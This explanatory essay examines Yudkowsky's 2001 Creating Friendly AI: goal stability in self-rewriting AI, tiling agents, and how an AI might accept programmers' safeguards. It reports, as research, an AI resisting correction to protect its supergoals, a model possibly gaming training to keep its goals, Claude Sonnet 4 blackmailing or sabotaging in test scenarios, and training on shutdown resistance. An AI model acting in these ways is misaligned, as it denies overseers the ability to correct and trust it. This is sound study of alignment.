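# Friendliness during self-improvement in Yudkowsky's Creating Friendly AI (2001)

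## The 2001 document and the theory of mind behind it

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (CFAI), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a near-book-length design for an artificial intelligence that stays benevolent while it rewrites its own code. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published it on 15 June 2001. Yudkowsky was then the institute's only available expert on the subject and expected to be lead researcher once it began building its own AI.

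In CFAI, "Friendly" with a capital F is a technical term for an AI that makes real-world plans and whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. Because the definition covers systems far above human ability as well as those just able to plan, the designers may not rely on the AI being too unintelligent to do harm or on its believing something false. Either approach might work for a while, but a system that keeps improving would outgrow both. Yudkowsky wanted a set of goals that the AI would itself carry over from each version of its code to the next.

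### Seed AI, supergoals and subgoals

Yudkowsky had in mind a "seed AI", a term he said in a mailing-list post, *Re: AI* (Yudkowsky, 1999), that he had invented. A seed AI understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can build new infrastructure with nanotechnology.

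Such an AI chooses actions by comparing the world as it is with the world as its goals describe it. CFAI divides these goals into supergoals, which the AI wants for their own sake, and subgoals, which it wants only because it predicts that they will lead to a supergoal. A subgoal's value therefore depends on a prediction. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI rates an action A at 23.75 and not doing A at 8.94, so it chooses A, whose net desirability is the difference, 14.81. An event E with an 83 per cent chance of leading to A inherits a desirability of 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If a later discovery lowers the rating of A to 19, A's net desirability drops to 10.06 and E's drops to 8.35, without anyone having to edit E by hand.

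The AI therefore corrects its subgoals as it learns. An AI that wants a wet sponge, and believes that fire makes sponges wet, will set the sponge on fire, but it will drop that subgoal once it observes that fire doesn't make sponges wet. Observation would not correct an AI whose supergoal is a burnt sponge, because there is no higher goal by which it could judge the supergoal wrong. Yudkowsky warned that the flexibility of subgoals does not automatically extend to supergoals, and that a designer who wants it there may have to build it in.

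### Content, acquisition and structure

Yudkowsky splits the work into three problems. Friendship content is building an AI that makes a certain decision correctly, Friendship acquisition is building one that can learn Friendliness, and Friendship structure is building one that wants to learn it. He thought acquisition was probably the hardest in absolute terms, but not specific to Friendly AI, because an AI that cannot learn difficult concepts is not yet intelligent enough to need Friendliness. Most of the design in *Creating Friendly AI* concerns structure, which other AI research would not solve along the way.

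CFAI's working assumption about the content of Friendliness is "volition-based Friendliness". The AI avoids causing involuntary pain, death or alteration, tries to do something about any it sees, and tries to fulfil the requests of sentient beings. Yudkowsky regarded programmer error in this content as nearly certain, so the architecture has to let the AI recover from it. He suggested that, with a good enough architecture, an untrained teacher who answered the AI's moral questions on gut instinct might (his emphasis) end up with the same Friendly AI as an expert.

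The structure has three main features. Under external reference semantics, the AI treats its current supergoals as uncertain hypotheses about Friendliness, not as the definition of it. Under shaper/anchor semantics, it treats the programmers' moral statements (anchors) as evidence about the deeper causes (shapers) of such judgements. Under causal validity semantics, it regards its own code and goal architecture as the product of human intentions that the programmers may have carried out wrongly.

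### Why caution means assuming a stronger AI

How robust all this must be depends on what one assumes about the AI. Yudkowsky explains his assumptions with the example of a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half as many drivers as forecast will pay the toll, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many as forecast, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Forecasters of AI tend to reason like the accountant, but Yudkowsky wanted designers to reason like the engineer. The main contrasts he drew are as follows.

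| Question | Cautious forecast | Cautious design |
|---|---|---|
| How does the AI improve itself? | Slowly, with human help or real-world tests | Rapidly, by its own direction |
| What does takeoff require? | Near-human intelligence | Perhaps no general intelligence at all |
| How long does it take? | Months or years to pass the human level | Weeks or hours to superintelligence |
| What change must Friendliness survive? | Minor change in intelligence and outlook | Drastic change in both |
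| Does the AI need human cooperation? | Yes, to succeed and survive | No, it has its own nanotechnology |
| Can humans undo a mistake? | Yes, someone can pull the plug | Not if the first version makes an unrecoverable one |

Other cautious assumptions in CFAI are that the hardware is faulty, that the AI could hide unFriendly thoughts if it tried, that the programmers make fundamental philosophical errors, and that nobody can forcibly constrain the AI. The fast case is a "hard takeoff". In *Milestones for GISAI*, published a few weeks after CFAI, Yudkowsky (2001) defined this as self-improvement that needs no significant further human input and does not halt until the AI is well past human intelligence.

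Creating Friendly AI gives two arguments for preparing for a very rapid takeoff. The weaker is Yudkowsky's forecast that such a takeoff was the most likely outcome, which has drawn objections of its own. The stronger is about stakes and doesn't depend on the forecast. A traffic-control AI could endanger a few million people, while an AI with nanotechnology could endanger everyone, so even a 0.1 per cent chance of the second should weigh about as much in planning as the certainty of the first. Yudkowsky disclaimed such strict arithmetic but thought it made a valid point about which scenarios to prepare for. Safeguards strong enough for the more dangerous scenario would also work in milder ones.

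The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a bridge built for tanks has its full strength when the first minivan crosses, whereas much of the structure in CFAI works only in an AI intelligent enough to run it. Yudkowsky said that causal validity semantics is impossible in an AI that does not know about its own code and its origins. A weak early system may therefore lack protections that a strong one would have. He also conceded that a designer can assume so much that the problem becomes insoluble. If the system that takes off is stupid enough, he doubted that any training would affect what it became.

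### From GISAI to LOGI

CFAI cites "General Intelligence and Seed AI" (GISAI) for its theory of how minds work. In September 2000 Yudkowsky interrupted his work on a long paper, "Coding a Transhuman AI", to write what he expected to be a small subpaper on Friendliness. He released the subpaper on 18 April 2001, when it was twice the length of the rest of the paper, 740 kilobytes against 360 (Yudkowsky, 2001, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*). A month later he split the whole paper into GISAI and CFAI.

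Yudkowsky (2002) later reworked the theory as a book chapter, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (LOGI), which is its fuller and better-known statement. A mailing-list message, *PAPER: Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), announced the draft on 21 April, ten months after CFAI. The printed version, Yudkowsky's *Levels of organization in general intelligence* (2007), takes up more than a hundred pages of *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. LOGI therefore cannot be a source for CFAI, but CFAI already contains the core of the theory in a summary of GISAI: intelligence is a sequence of thoughts, thoughts consist of concepts, a mind abstracts concepts from experience in its sensory modalities, and the modalities run on code.

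### Five levels of a mind

LOGI arranges these into five levels, each built on the one below. The lowest is code, which corresponds to neurons in a brain. Next are the sensory modalities, such as sight and hearing, which in animals come closest to being hardwired. The visual cortex detects edges, shading and motion, but it contains nothing specific to butterflies. Concepts are patterns that a mind abstracts from similar experiences, stores, and can impose on a mental image, such as using the concept "red" to imagine red grass. A thought is a disposable structure of concepts, and the typical example is a spoken sentence. Deliberation, the top level, strings thoughts together to explain, predict, plan and design.

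Yudkowsky asks the reader to picture a triangular light bulb to show how much the mind does below the level of words. He himself pictured a pyramid with rounded edges. In under a second, his mind had to take the shape from "triangular" and ignore its colour, turn a flat figure into a solid one, and smooth the corners because sharp glass cuts. He offers this as an illustration, not as evidence. Many earlier AI systems stored "light bulb" as a bare label linked to other labels, which has no internal structure that could carry out these steps.

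Yudkowsky called the omission of lower levels the most damaging mistake in the field. He compared it to a team that does not know how a processor adds and instead tries to list every sum, which for two 32-bit numbers would take eighteen billion billion entries. He ranked hardwiring what a mind should learn as the second-worst mistake. A handwritten concept tends to be opaque, so the AI's other parts cannot modify it, and isolated from the neighbouring concepts the AI would have picked up while learning it. If programmers need a few handwritten concepts to get started, the AI should replace them with its own as early as possible.

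The theory was not based on a working system. Yudkowsky said he planned to test it by building an AI once the institute had the money.

### LOGI on self-improvement

Part III of LOGI considers what might follow if somebody built a general intelligence, and lists advantages that an artificial mind could have over a human one. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while chips execute billions of steps in sequence. An AI could inspect and alter the lower workings of its own thought, which humans cannot do. It could also have a sensory modality for code, which human programmers lack, so that they work, in Yudkowsky's phrase, like blind painters. An AI can also add hardware. Evolution took some five million years to enlarge the prefrontal capacity of the human line about sixfold, while computing power that doubles every eighteen months grows sixfold in 3.9 years.

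The central distinction is between weak and strong self-improvement. In a weakly self-improving process, a fixed improver works on a growing stock of material. Yudkowsky's standard example is human culture, in which knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get but the brains that do the work stay the same. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains feed back into the improver. He did not conclude that growth would be exponential. He expected human programmers to do nearly all the work early in the AI's development, and he called recursive self-improvement a consequence of seed AI and "not a cheap way to achieve AI". Later progress would depend on whether each round of improvement revealed enough new improvements to carry the AI to the next round.

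Yudkowsky argued from this that AI would not stay long at the human level. Humans are only the first species clever enough to study the matter, and it would be a strange coincidence if the limits of silicon, neurons and programming all matched theirs exactly. This is a fair argument against a long pause at the human level, but it does not establish a takeoff in weeks or hours. Yudkowsky said he had no idea where open-ended self-improvement begins or how fast it would go. CFAI's case for preparing for a hard takeoff therefore has to rest mainly on the stakes.

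Part III does not discuss Friendliness, so CFAI remains the source for how a self-improving AI would keep its goals. In one aside, Yudkowsky calls it disturbing that self-improvement might start in a system without deliberation, because he could see no way to bring such a system within "the human moral frame of reference". He also says that he wants AI because it would benefit civilization, but that the paper does not cover the reasons.

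### Teaching Friendliness as a concept

CFAI takes from the theory a restriction on the programmers, who write the code for the modalities but not the concepts, and Friendliness is a concept. Yudkowsky says that once the structure is in place, teaching an AI Friendliness is essentially the same as teaching it anything else, except that each lesson must come before the AI is powerful enough to make the mistake the lesson prevents.

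An AI that could form even simple concepts unaided was still a long way off. In Yudkowsky's building plan of August 2001, the programmers would start by making a symbol for "three billiard balls" by hand. Later they would delete it and place the AI in a model world where the concept is obvious and useful, to see whether the AI formed it again unaided. The last step was for the AI to form the concept "number" by itself, which he expected to be extremely difficult. Friendliness is surely harder. But he thought most of the structure in *Creating Friendly AI* could go into a fairly early system, with little real content to fill it.

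In CFAI, the programmer teaches a concept through the "trainable difference", finding situations in which the concept's presence makes a visible difference. At its simplest, the programmer types "You have been Friendly" after some actions and "You have not been Friendly" after others. An AI with only this to go on has no reason to look beyond the typed words and could mistake them for Friendliness itself.

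The programmer therefore lets the AI see her typing mistakes. She types "You have been Fierndly", notices the error, types a correction, and explains that a mistaken keystroke produced the odd word. An AI that can follow the explanation can now model what happened. The programmer intended a sentence, but an unintended slip of the finger changed what appeared on the screen. She compared the screen with what she had meant, inferred the slip, and corrected it. In this model, the keystrokes are only one effect of her intention and may not match it. Yudkowsky expected an AI this capable to have guessed the right word long before, but he would still have it wait for her confirmation before acting.

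Repeating this step takes the AI further back into the programmer's mind. It next learns about mistakes of thought, starting with errors of fact, as when she gives an instruction based on a false belief and withdraws it after finding out. The AI usually lets later statements override earlier ones, but it should stop and ask when a small remark would overturn a great deal. Eventually it has to learn that the programmer's ideas are valid because she reasons by valid rules, not simply because she has them. Otherwise it could make any idea valid by altering her mind so that she believed it. Yudkowsky thought the best way to teach this was philosophical conversation, in which the AI would check its guesses about her reasoning and treat them as less certain than what she had told it explicitly.

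The example has a gap because the correction is also typed. An AI could explain everything it saw with the rule "the latest keystrokes count", which is close to the reflex CFAI gives it at the start. To prefer the explanation based on intentions, the AI must already understand what the programmer means when she explains herself, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. The lesson therefore only helps an AI that already understands human minds well, by showing it where to apply that understanding.

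### Later standing

Yudkowsky soon replaced the theory's account of Friendliness. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. He still approved of his earlier decision to work on structure before content, but said that his younger self had not got the theory right, "not even close". About ten years after CFAI was published, participants in an online discussion, *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, called it obsolete and largely superseded by the 2004 paper. Several still recommended it, and one reported that some people at the institute found points in it that nobody had made elsewhere.

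By then Yudkowsky had long since stopped sending readers to it. In June 2006 he circulated a draft chapter, "Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk", as the new standard introduction to Friendly AI. In the announcement, quoted in *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006), he asked that any links to CFAI be changed to point to the new chapter.

LOGI fared somewhat better. In *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, a message of 14 July, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that many of his opinions had changed since 2002. He no longer called intelligence "complex" unless he could say specifically how, since the word explained nothing, and he would now call the growth of human culture accelerating rather than exponential. He still thought LOGI a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved. He also kept the distinction between weak and strong self-improvement but stated it more carefully.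 He had once written that a seed AI is a strongly self-improving process, but he now said only that people should be able to build certain kinds of mind that improve themselves in the strong sense.

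## How a self-rewriting AI would keep its goals

Programmers cannot keep a seed AI Friendly with an unbreakable rule, because once mature it can rewrite even its own goals. If it concludes that an action ought to have a desirability of 28, it can write 28 into its goal system. What it believes it should want and what it does want are therefore interchangeable, which Creating Friendly AI calls the equivalence of self and self-image. "You cannot coerce a self-modifying AI", Yudkowsky wrote, and the programmers have already lost if the AI stops wanting to be Friendly.

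Yudkowsky thought that a Friendly AI able to rewrite itself would not simply rewrite its goals. It would judge a change to its own code as it judges any other action, by predicting how well the result would fulfil its current goals. It would predict that unFriendly goals would make it do unFriendly things, so it would not want them. It would still accept a change that it found justified. The programmers therefore need to get the AI to see bad changes as bad, but they do not need to stop it from changing its goals.

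### What survives a rewrite

A design feature survives repeated rewriting on two conditions. The AI's picture of itself must include the feature, or some other change may overwrite it. The AI's current goals must also give it a reason to want the feature, or it will discard the code as useless. In a young AI, the reason may be only that the programmers say the feature is a good idea, which *Creating Friendly AI* calls a "programmer affirmation". The programmers or the AI must fill in the real reason later.

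Yudkowsky gave the example of code that makes an AI believe the sky is green whatever its sensors show. A young AI would believe it, but once the AI could form beliefs about its own beliefs, it would notice that this one ignored all evidence and correct it. He expected the same to happen to any inhibition that the AI had no reason of its own to keep. The programmers would then need more inhibitions to protect the original one, and still more to keep the AI from thinking about the subject at all, until every gain in its intelligence was a threat. He called this the Adversarial Swamp.

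The alternative is to give the AI only features it would eventually have invented itself. Suppose a programmer adds a faster sorting algorithm. If somebody later swaps in a slower one, the AI will switch back when it notices. If they also erase its memory of the faster algorithm, it will look for the fastest one it can devise. If they delete the sorting function, it will write a new one, unless the loss has left it unable to. Yudkowsky called this self-production and drew a general rule: "Any subgoal that cannot be self-produced is unstable."

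The rule lets programmers add a temporary safeguard that the AI is too young to work out for itself, as long as it would get there in time. A patch with no true reason behind it will last only until the AI is intelligent enough to spot the flaw. People can connect almost any subgoal to almost any supergoal, so being able to think of a justification is not enough. Yudkowsky suggested a harder test, in which programmers ask whether they would still make the same decision if the only way to get a Friendly AI were to upload themselves and modify themselves into one.

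CFAI treats supergoals and the AI's own code the same way it treats a subgoal such as sorting. Under causal validity semantics, a line of code is only evidence that some programmer thought it was a good idea. Writing a craving for ice cream into the source code should therefore work only if typing the suggestion at the console would have worked just as well. Yudkowsky accepted that this is partly circular, since the AI has to judge its goal system by standards that system already contains. The AI should still be able to turn its goal system into a description, evaluate the description like any other information, and choose to keep running the system.

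### Eurisko's failures and the ban that replaces a lock

The danger of a program corrupting its own goals was already real in 1983, when Douglas Lenat published an account of Eurisko, a program that discovered new rules of thumb and scored each one for its worth. CFAI quotes his description of two failures. One of the first rules Eurisko wrote quickly reached nearly the maximum score of 999. Lenat eventually found that this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Another rule held that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be deleted. That rule was also machine-made, and it happened to be one of the first Eurisko deleted.

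Eurisko's rules could modify any safeguard written into its code, so Lenat sealed off a small layer that the rest of the system could not change. Yudkowsky thought this would probably work in the early stages of any AI, but not in the long term. He proposed instead that an AI treat any change that explicitly refers to its goal system as possibly problematic, and not make the change if it cannot predict the consequences. The AI would follow this ban because its programmers had told it that such a change would probably turn out very badly. As it learned what the goal system is for and got better at prediction, it could safely allow more changes.

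An AI can protect the memory that stores its goals as a means of fulfilling them. Yudkowsky answered the objection that this is circular by distinguishing the content of a goal from its representation in memory. Someone who says he cares about hamburgers because otherwise he would own fewer hamburgers is arguing in a circle. The AI is more like someone who refuses a lobotomy because he values his intelligence, which is not circular even though his frontal lobes take part in the decision.

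This also gives the AI a reason not to do what Eurisko's credit-claiming rule did. Suppose a subgoal has a 90 per cent chance of leading to its parent goal. Raising the stored figure to 100 per cent would make the AI pursue the subgoal harder, which would harm its other goals. An AI that looks far enough ahead will see that harm and leave the figure unchanged.

The design is weakest when the AI does not look far enough ahead. The AI can rewrite a ban stored as a belief, and if it cannot foresee the harm in rewriting its goals, it may not foresee the harm in rewriting that belief either. Lenat's sealed layer covers the earliest stage, but the AI could later become clever enough to get round the seal before it is clever enough to see why it shouldn't. The design works only if that period is short or the AI is harmless during it.

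### Why CFAI rejects evolution

Another way to improve an AI is to breed it, by making many copies with random changes, testing them and keeping the best. Yudkowsky thought this wasteful for a mind that can think about its own design. He imagined an AI with 1,000 units of computing power, for which testing one proposed change takes 10. It could use 990 units to think up a single change, 90 for each of ten changes, 10 for each of fifty, or none for a hundred random changes. Natural evolution is limited to the last option, but a seed AI can choose any of them. He expected thinking to work better than random change except in very young AIs and in components about as small as a sorting function. He did not calculate the odds of success for each option, and he acknowledged that others disagreed.

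Yudkowsky objected on safety grounds to breeding AIs. A self-modifying AI can foresee that a change would damage its Friendliness and reject it. Random mutation has no foresight, so a breeding programme preserves only what its tests reward. If the test is chess, any set of supergoals will eventually become "win at chess". Even a desire to reproduce would become a desire to win, since winning is the only way to reproduce. The AIs would evolve an instinct to protect their pawns but not their own memory, which no game puts at risk. To preserve Friendliness, the tests would have to cover as wide a range of situations as the real world, and Yudkowsky doubted that any could.

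In case somebody tried to breed AIs anyway, Yudkowsky sketched a less dangerous way to do it. The breeders would start from an AI that already had causal validity semantics, evolve its components separately, and exempt the goal system from mutation. The AIs would screen each mutation with a tenth of their capacity and then again with all of it. If a harmful mutation got past the weaker screen, the breeders should abandon the format. He thought such a project would probably work out but be substantially less safe than self-modification.

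### Where the sorting example falls short

A programmer and an AI can time two sorting algorithms and will agree on which is faster. Friendliness has no comparable objective measure, so an AI will reinvent a deleted safeguard only if its moral judgement and the programmers' move towards the same answer as both learn more. CFAI compares a difference between their judgements to a disagreement about whether the sky is sea-green or turquoise, which better information would settle. Yudkowsky assumes here that the judgements will converge and defends the assumption later, in his account of Friendship structure. If careful reasoners could end up with different versions of Friendliness, the AI would regenerate its own version, even if it differed from the programmers'.

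Self-production works equally well for bad goals. The AI in Yudkowsky's sorting example may be "Friendly or unFriendly, it makes no difference". An AI whose supergoal is a burnt sponge would reject any change that made it stop wanting burnt sponges, and would restore whatever features helped it to burn them. An AI could keep good goals this way once it had them, but the same mechanism would make an early mistake harder to correct.

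Yudkowsky lists "preserving the current supergoal content" among the subgoals that an AI should not have. *Creating Friendly AI* guards against this subgoal with external reference semantics, in which the AI treats its supergoals as uncertain hypotheses. Such an AI wants its supergoals to be true, so it has a reason to let the programmers correct them. But it must have this attitude before it is able to resist correction, because an AI that starts without the attitude won't gain it by rewriting itself.

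An AI that wants to keep a goal may still fail to, because it may misjudge what a rewrite will do. This is especially true when the rewritten version will be more intelligent and will think of things the present one cannot. Twelve years after CFAI, Yudkowsky tried to formulate this problem mathematically.

### Tiling agents

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff circulated a draft paper, announced in the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, that modelled self-modification with "tiling" agents. These agents approve the construction of agents very like themselves, with similar goals, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains, each agent's goal is a logical statement rather than a utility function to maximize, and the agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action achieves the goal. Building a successor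 is one of the available actions.

The successor will also act on proofs, and the first agent does not know in advance which ones, so it has to establish that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, the agent has to prove that its own reasoning is sound, and a theorem of the logician Martin Löb prevents this. Löb showed that if a formal system of the relevant kind can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can already prove P. A system that could prove that conditional for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. The agent can still approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that the agent cannot even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it uses before the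 modification. One remedy in that paper is to restrict which parts of its source code the machine may rewrite, similar to what Lenat did with Eurisko.

Researchers have tried several ways around this "Löbian obstacle". One is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for agents that reason about themselves, and offers two that avoid the problem. Another is to give up proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that proofs can't provide certainty about the environment, because they rest on assumed probabilities, including the probability that the agent's memory is reliable.

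Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch basic results for agents that reason probabilistically and maximize expected utility. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but had not shown that any agent reasoning this way would tile. In the paper's definition, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that later self, given the chance. A set of properties tiles if the agent trusts its later selves even when the available modifications could remove those properties. Demski and his co-authors do not expect a desirable property to tile in isolation, because everything else that the argument relies on must last too. CFAI has a similar but less formal requirement that an AI's features all follow from the same principles.

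Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they act as they would have wanted to commit to acting before learning what situation they are in. In the simplest case, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Every policy that includes self-modification has a counterpart that produces the same outward behaviour without it. If the world responds only to behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never has a positive reason to modify itself. But because this agent has already made all its decisions, it never has to trust a later one.

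A more realistic agent decides one situation at a time and does not know what it will choose later. For this agent, Demski and colleagues need five assumptions. One is that each self-modification changes a single response and cannot force further self-modifications, which rules out the long chains of rewriting that define a seed AI. Another is that the agent rates its future choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew what the choice was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated set of research notes, relaxes this assumption and finds that an error in the estimate carries over to the final result without growing. The 2025 paper says that tiling theorems still have "a long way to go" before they are of significant practical use. Such a theorem would also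 not show whether the goals were worth keeping.

### Two findings from 2026

Unlike the AI in CFAI, language models acquire their dispositions through training that their developers run. This training is in one respect closer to the breeding programme that Yudkowsky rejected, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, although it does not work by blind mutation. Two findings from 2026 can still be compared with his argument, though neither team set out to test CFAI.

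Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions would shape future models. They noticed this at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, while reading transcripts of standard tests that did not mention training or future models. When deciding what to do, for example, the model took into account that training might reinforce a misaligned action and make similar actions more likely later. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of reward-seeking and elaborate reasoning about the training process.

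This is a weak form of what CFAI expected of a seed AI, which judges changes to itself by its current goals. GLM-5.3 cannot edit its weights in these tests, but it reasons as though it could influence them through its behaviour. It appears to believe that it is protecting the goals its developers intended. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could reason the same way, behave well during training so that training doesn't change its goals, and pursue them afterwards. This would be the burnt-sponge problem in a working system. By CFAI's standard, even good intentions would not be enough, because an AI should want its goals to be right more than it wants to preserve them.

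The other finding is about whether giving an AI reasons for a disposition makes it last. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, in fictional scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI resisted the temptation reduced this only to 15 per cent. When the AI in the training examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much of this material.

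They then tried examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. These examples were much less like the test, yet 3 million tokens (word fragments) of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of the tempting scenarios, and they gave better results on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate was 19 per cent.

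These results fit Yudkowsky's view that a rule with a reason holds up better than one without. They only partly support his mechanism, because the researchers chose the reasons and the model had no opportunity to reject them. The reasons were also explanations addressed to users, which may differ from what produces the model's behaviour. Two other observations are relevant to his condition that a feature must appear in the AI's picture of itself. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on documents about the constitution gave different answers when Kutasov and colleagues asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and this gap remained even in the later Claude Opus 4.5.

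*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tests the same idea on small open models of about four billion parameters, and also reports that behaviour generalizes better when training includes the reason for it. The three behaviours were putting a final answer in a box, showing concern for animals, and resisting shutdown. Since resisting shutdown was among them, the result suggests that a reason could help unwanted dispositions generalize too.

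## Agreement between AI and programmers, and tests of the AI's judgement

Programmers who cannot coerce a self-rewriting AI need its consent for every safeguard they put on it. Yudkowsky thought an AI could agree to more than token measures, including safeguards that a human in its place would refuse, as long as both the AI and the programmers think about the AI in the third person.

### Unity of will

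Many moral statements contain a hidden reference to the speaker. If John Doe tells Sally Smith that his philosophy is "Look out for John Doe", she takes it as advice to look out for Sally Smith. Yudkowsky thought people make this substitution so automatically that John cannot recommend the literal version to her. But if a third party, Pat Fanatic, says that his philosophy is to worship the great leader John Doe, Sally takes him literally. Similarly, two people judging how far to trust a stranger can expect to roughly agree, because neither of them is the stranger.

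When these speaker-dependent terms drop out of a decision, CFAI calls the result "unity of will". Whether to trust the AI then becomes a factual question about its architecture and maturity, how well people have tested it, and how likely it is to fail. A young Friendly AI that examined another AI of similar design would presumably call it new and untested and recommend safeguards. If it judges its own source code the same way, it should recommend safeguards for itself.

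Yudkowsky expected third-person thinking to come naturally to AIs and to be very hard for humans, so he gave most of the work to the programmer, who has to stop expecting the AI to favour itself. Kutasov and colleagues found a gap between models' answers about Claude and their answers about "you", which casts some doubt on the idea that third-person thinking comes naturally to AIs.

The AI and the programmers will still disagree sometimes, but Yudkowsky gave two reasons why small differences should not grow into conflict. The AI values cooperation, so it would oppose the programmers only over something worth more than cooperation. It also expects better information to settle most disputes, so it can leave them to its wiser future self. The two sides need to disagree openly only when something important is at stake immediately, such as a human life, or when the programmers are about to make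 a change that could permanently damage Friendliness. Even then, a young AI should complain as much as possible and then do what the humans decide. Yudkowsky found it hard to think of a catastrophic error that a young AI would notice and well-meaning programmers would ignore.

### When a Friendly AI would accept a safeguard

The AI's "own interests", as a human would call them, are mostly its power to get things done. A Friendly AI wants this power only because it usually serves Friendliness. If its Friendliness might fail, the AI has a reason to want the failed version of itself to have less power. Yudkowsky argued that when the chance of failure is significant, a safeguard is worth having if it hampers a Friendly AI slightly and an unFriendly one greatly.

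He made the argument in words, but it is easy to write as a formula. Let *p* be the chance that the AI fails, *B* the benefit of the safeguard if it has failed, and *c* the cost of the safeguard if it has not. A Friendly AI accepts when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*c*.

In an illustrative case, the safeguard is a pause in self-improvement and the AI puts its chance of failure at 5 per cent. The pause brings a benefit (*B*) of 1,000 if the AI would otherwise fail and a loss (*c*) of 10 if it would not. The expected benefit is 50 and the expected loss is 9.5, so the AI agrees to the pause. If it put its chance of failure at 0.5 per cent, it would refuse, because the expected benefit would be 5 and the expected loss 9.95. The break-even chance of failure is *c*/(*B* + *c*), here just under 1 per cent.

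Agreement therefore depends heavily on who estimates *p*. Yudkowsky argued that an AI willing to accept the programmers' best guess about another AI's reliability will also accept their guess about its own. He added that the guess has to be correct because a maturing AI will check it.

At first, the AI's confidence in the programmers also comes from the programmers. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this is circular and thought it harmless if they are reliable, but it limits how much the AI can trust them, because untrustworthy programmers would also describe themselves as trustworthy. If the AI learns from other sources that there is at least a 0.2 per cent chance that human bias has inflated everything they say, nothing they type can raise its confidence above 99.8 per cent. The agreement can still hold if the AI thinks its own reasoning is more likely to be wrong than theirs. A deliberate lie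 about something basic would do much more damage, because the AI would also have to suspect the methods they taught it for detecting lies.

### Why an AI that is certain of its goals resists correction

The formula assumes that the AI can recognise that its own goals might be wrong. CFAI gives the example of an AI that cannot do this because it takes its supergoals to be correct by definition. The AI has three supergoals, and the programmers want to remove the third. If the AI stops them, its future self will work for all three supergoals instead of only two. The AI judges this outcome to be better by its current supergoals, so it stops them.

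Subgoals don't cause this problem, because the AI can see in advance that dropping one would be an improvement if evidence turned up against it. Under external reference semantics, it can reason the same way about its supergoals. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the plan has an 81 per cent chance of being Friendly.

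The doubt about the description doesn't affect most choices because it applies equally to all the options. It matters when an option would cut the AI off from further information. Suppose Friendliness could be X or Y, and the AI has a 90 per cent chance of choosing correctly if it asks the programmers but only 50 per cent if it doesn't. Asking is better whether Friendliness is X or Y, so the AI has a reason to keep the programmers able to correct it even before it knows what the correction will be.

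Yudkowsky calculated how much a programmer's answer could change an AI's confidence that an action is Friendly. In his example, the AI starts 90 per cent sure. It believes that the programmer approves Friendly actions 80 per cent of the time and almost never condemns them, and that she condemns unFriendly actions 90 per cent of the time and approves them 1 per cent of the time. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, the action is Friendly and she approves it in 72,000, and it is unFriendly and she approves it in 100. Her approval therefore raises the AI's confidence to 72,000/72,100, or 99.86 per cent. If she condemns the action, the AI becomes 99.90 per cent sure that it is unFriendly. If she says nothing, the AI's confidence that the action is Friendly rises to 95.24 per cent, because she is more likely to comment on unFriendly actions than on Friendly ones.

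Yudkowsky warned that attaching probabilities to supergoals is not enough, because whatever signal changes the probabilities can become the real goal and reduce the supergoals to stand-ins for it. He illustrated this with imaginary conversations in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the Universe into copies of the programmer. After a patch makes the programmer's satisfaction with the AI's goals the top goal, the AI offers to rewire his brain to maximize that satisfaction. A better design accepts his correction but has already transformed the Midwest while they were talking. Only the last version checks with him first, because a ten-second delay does much less harm than obliterating the Midwest by mistake.

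The better versions treat the programmer's words as evidence because a sane programmer is usually roughly right. They aim at what his words refer to, and give his approval no value of its own. This leaves open what the words refer to. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) complained that the institute's earlier guidelines on Friendly AI relied on terms such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. The complaint applies here too, because an AI can treat its goals as hypotheses only if something determines which hypothesis is true, and CFAI leaves the AI to do much of the work of finding out.

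### The objections in *Corrigibility*

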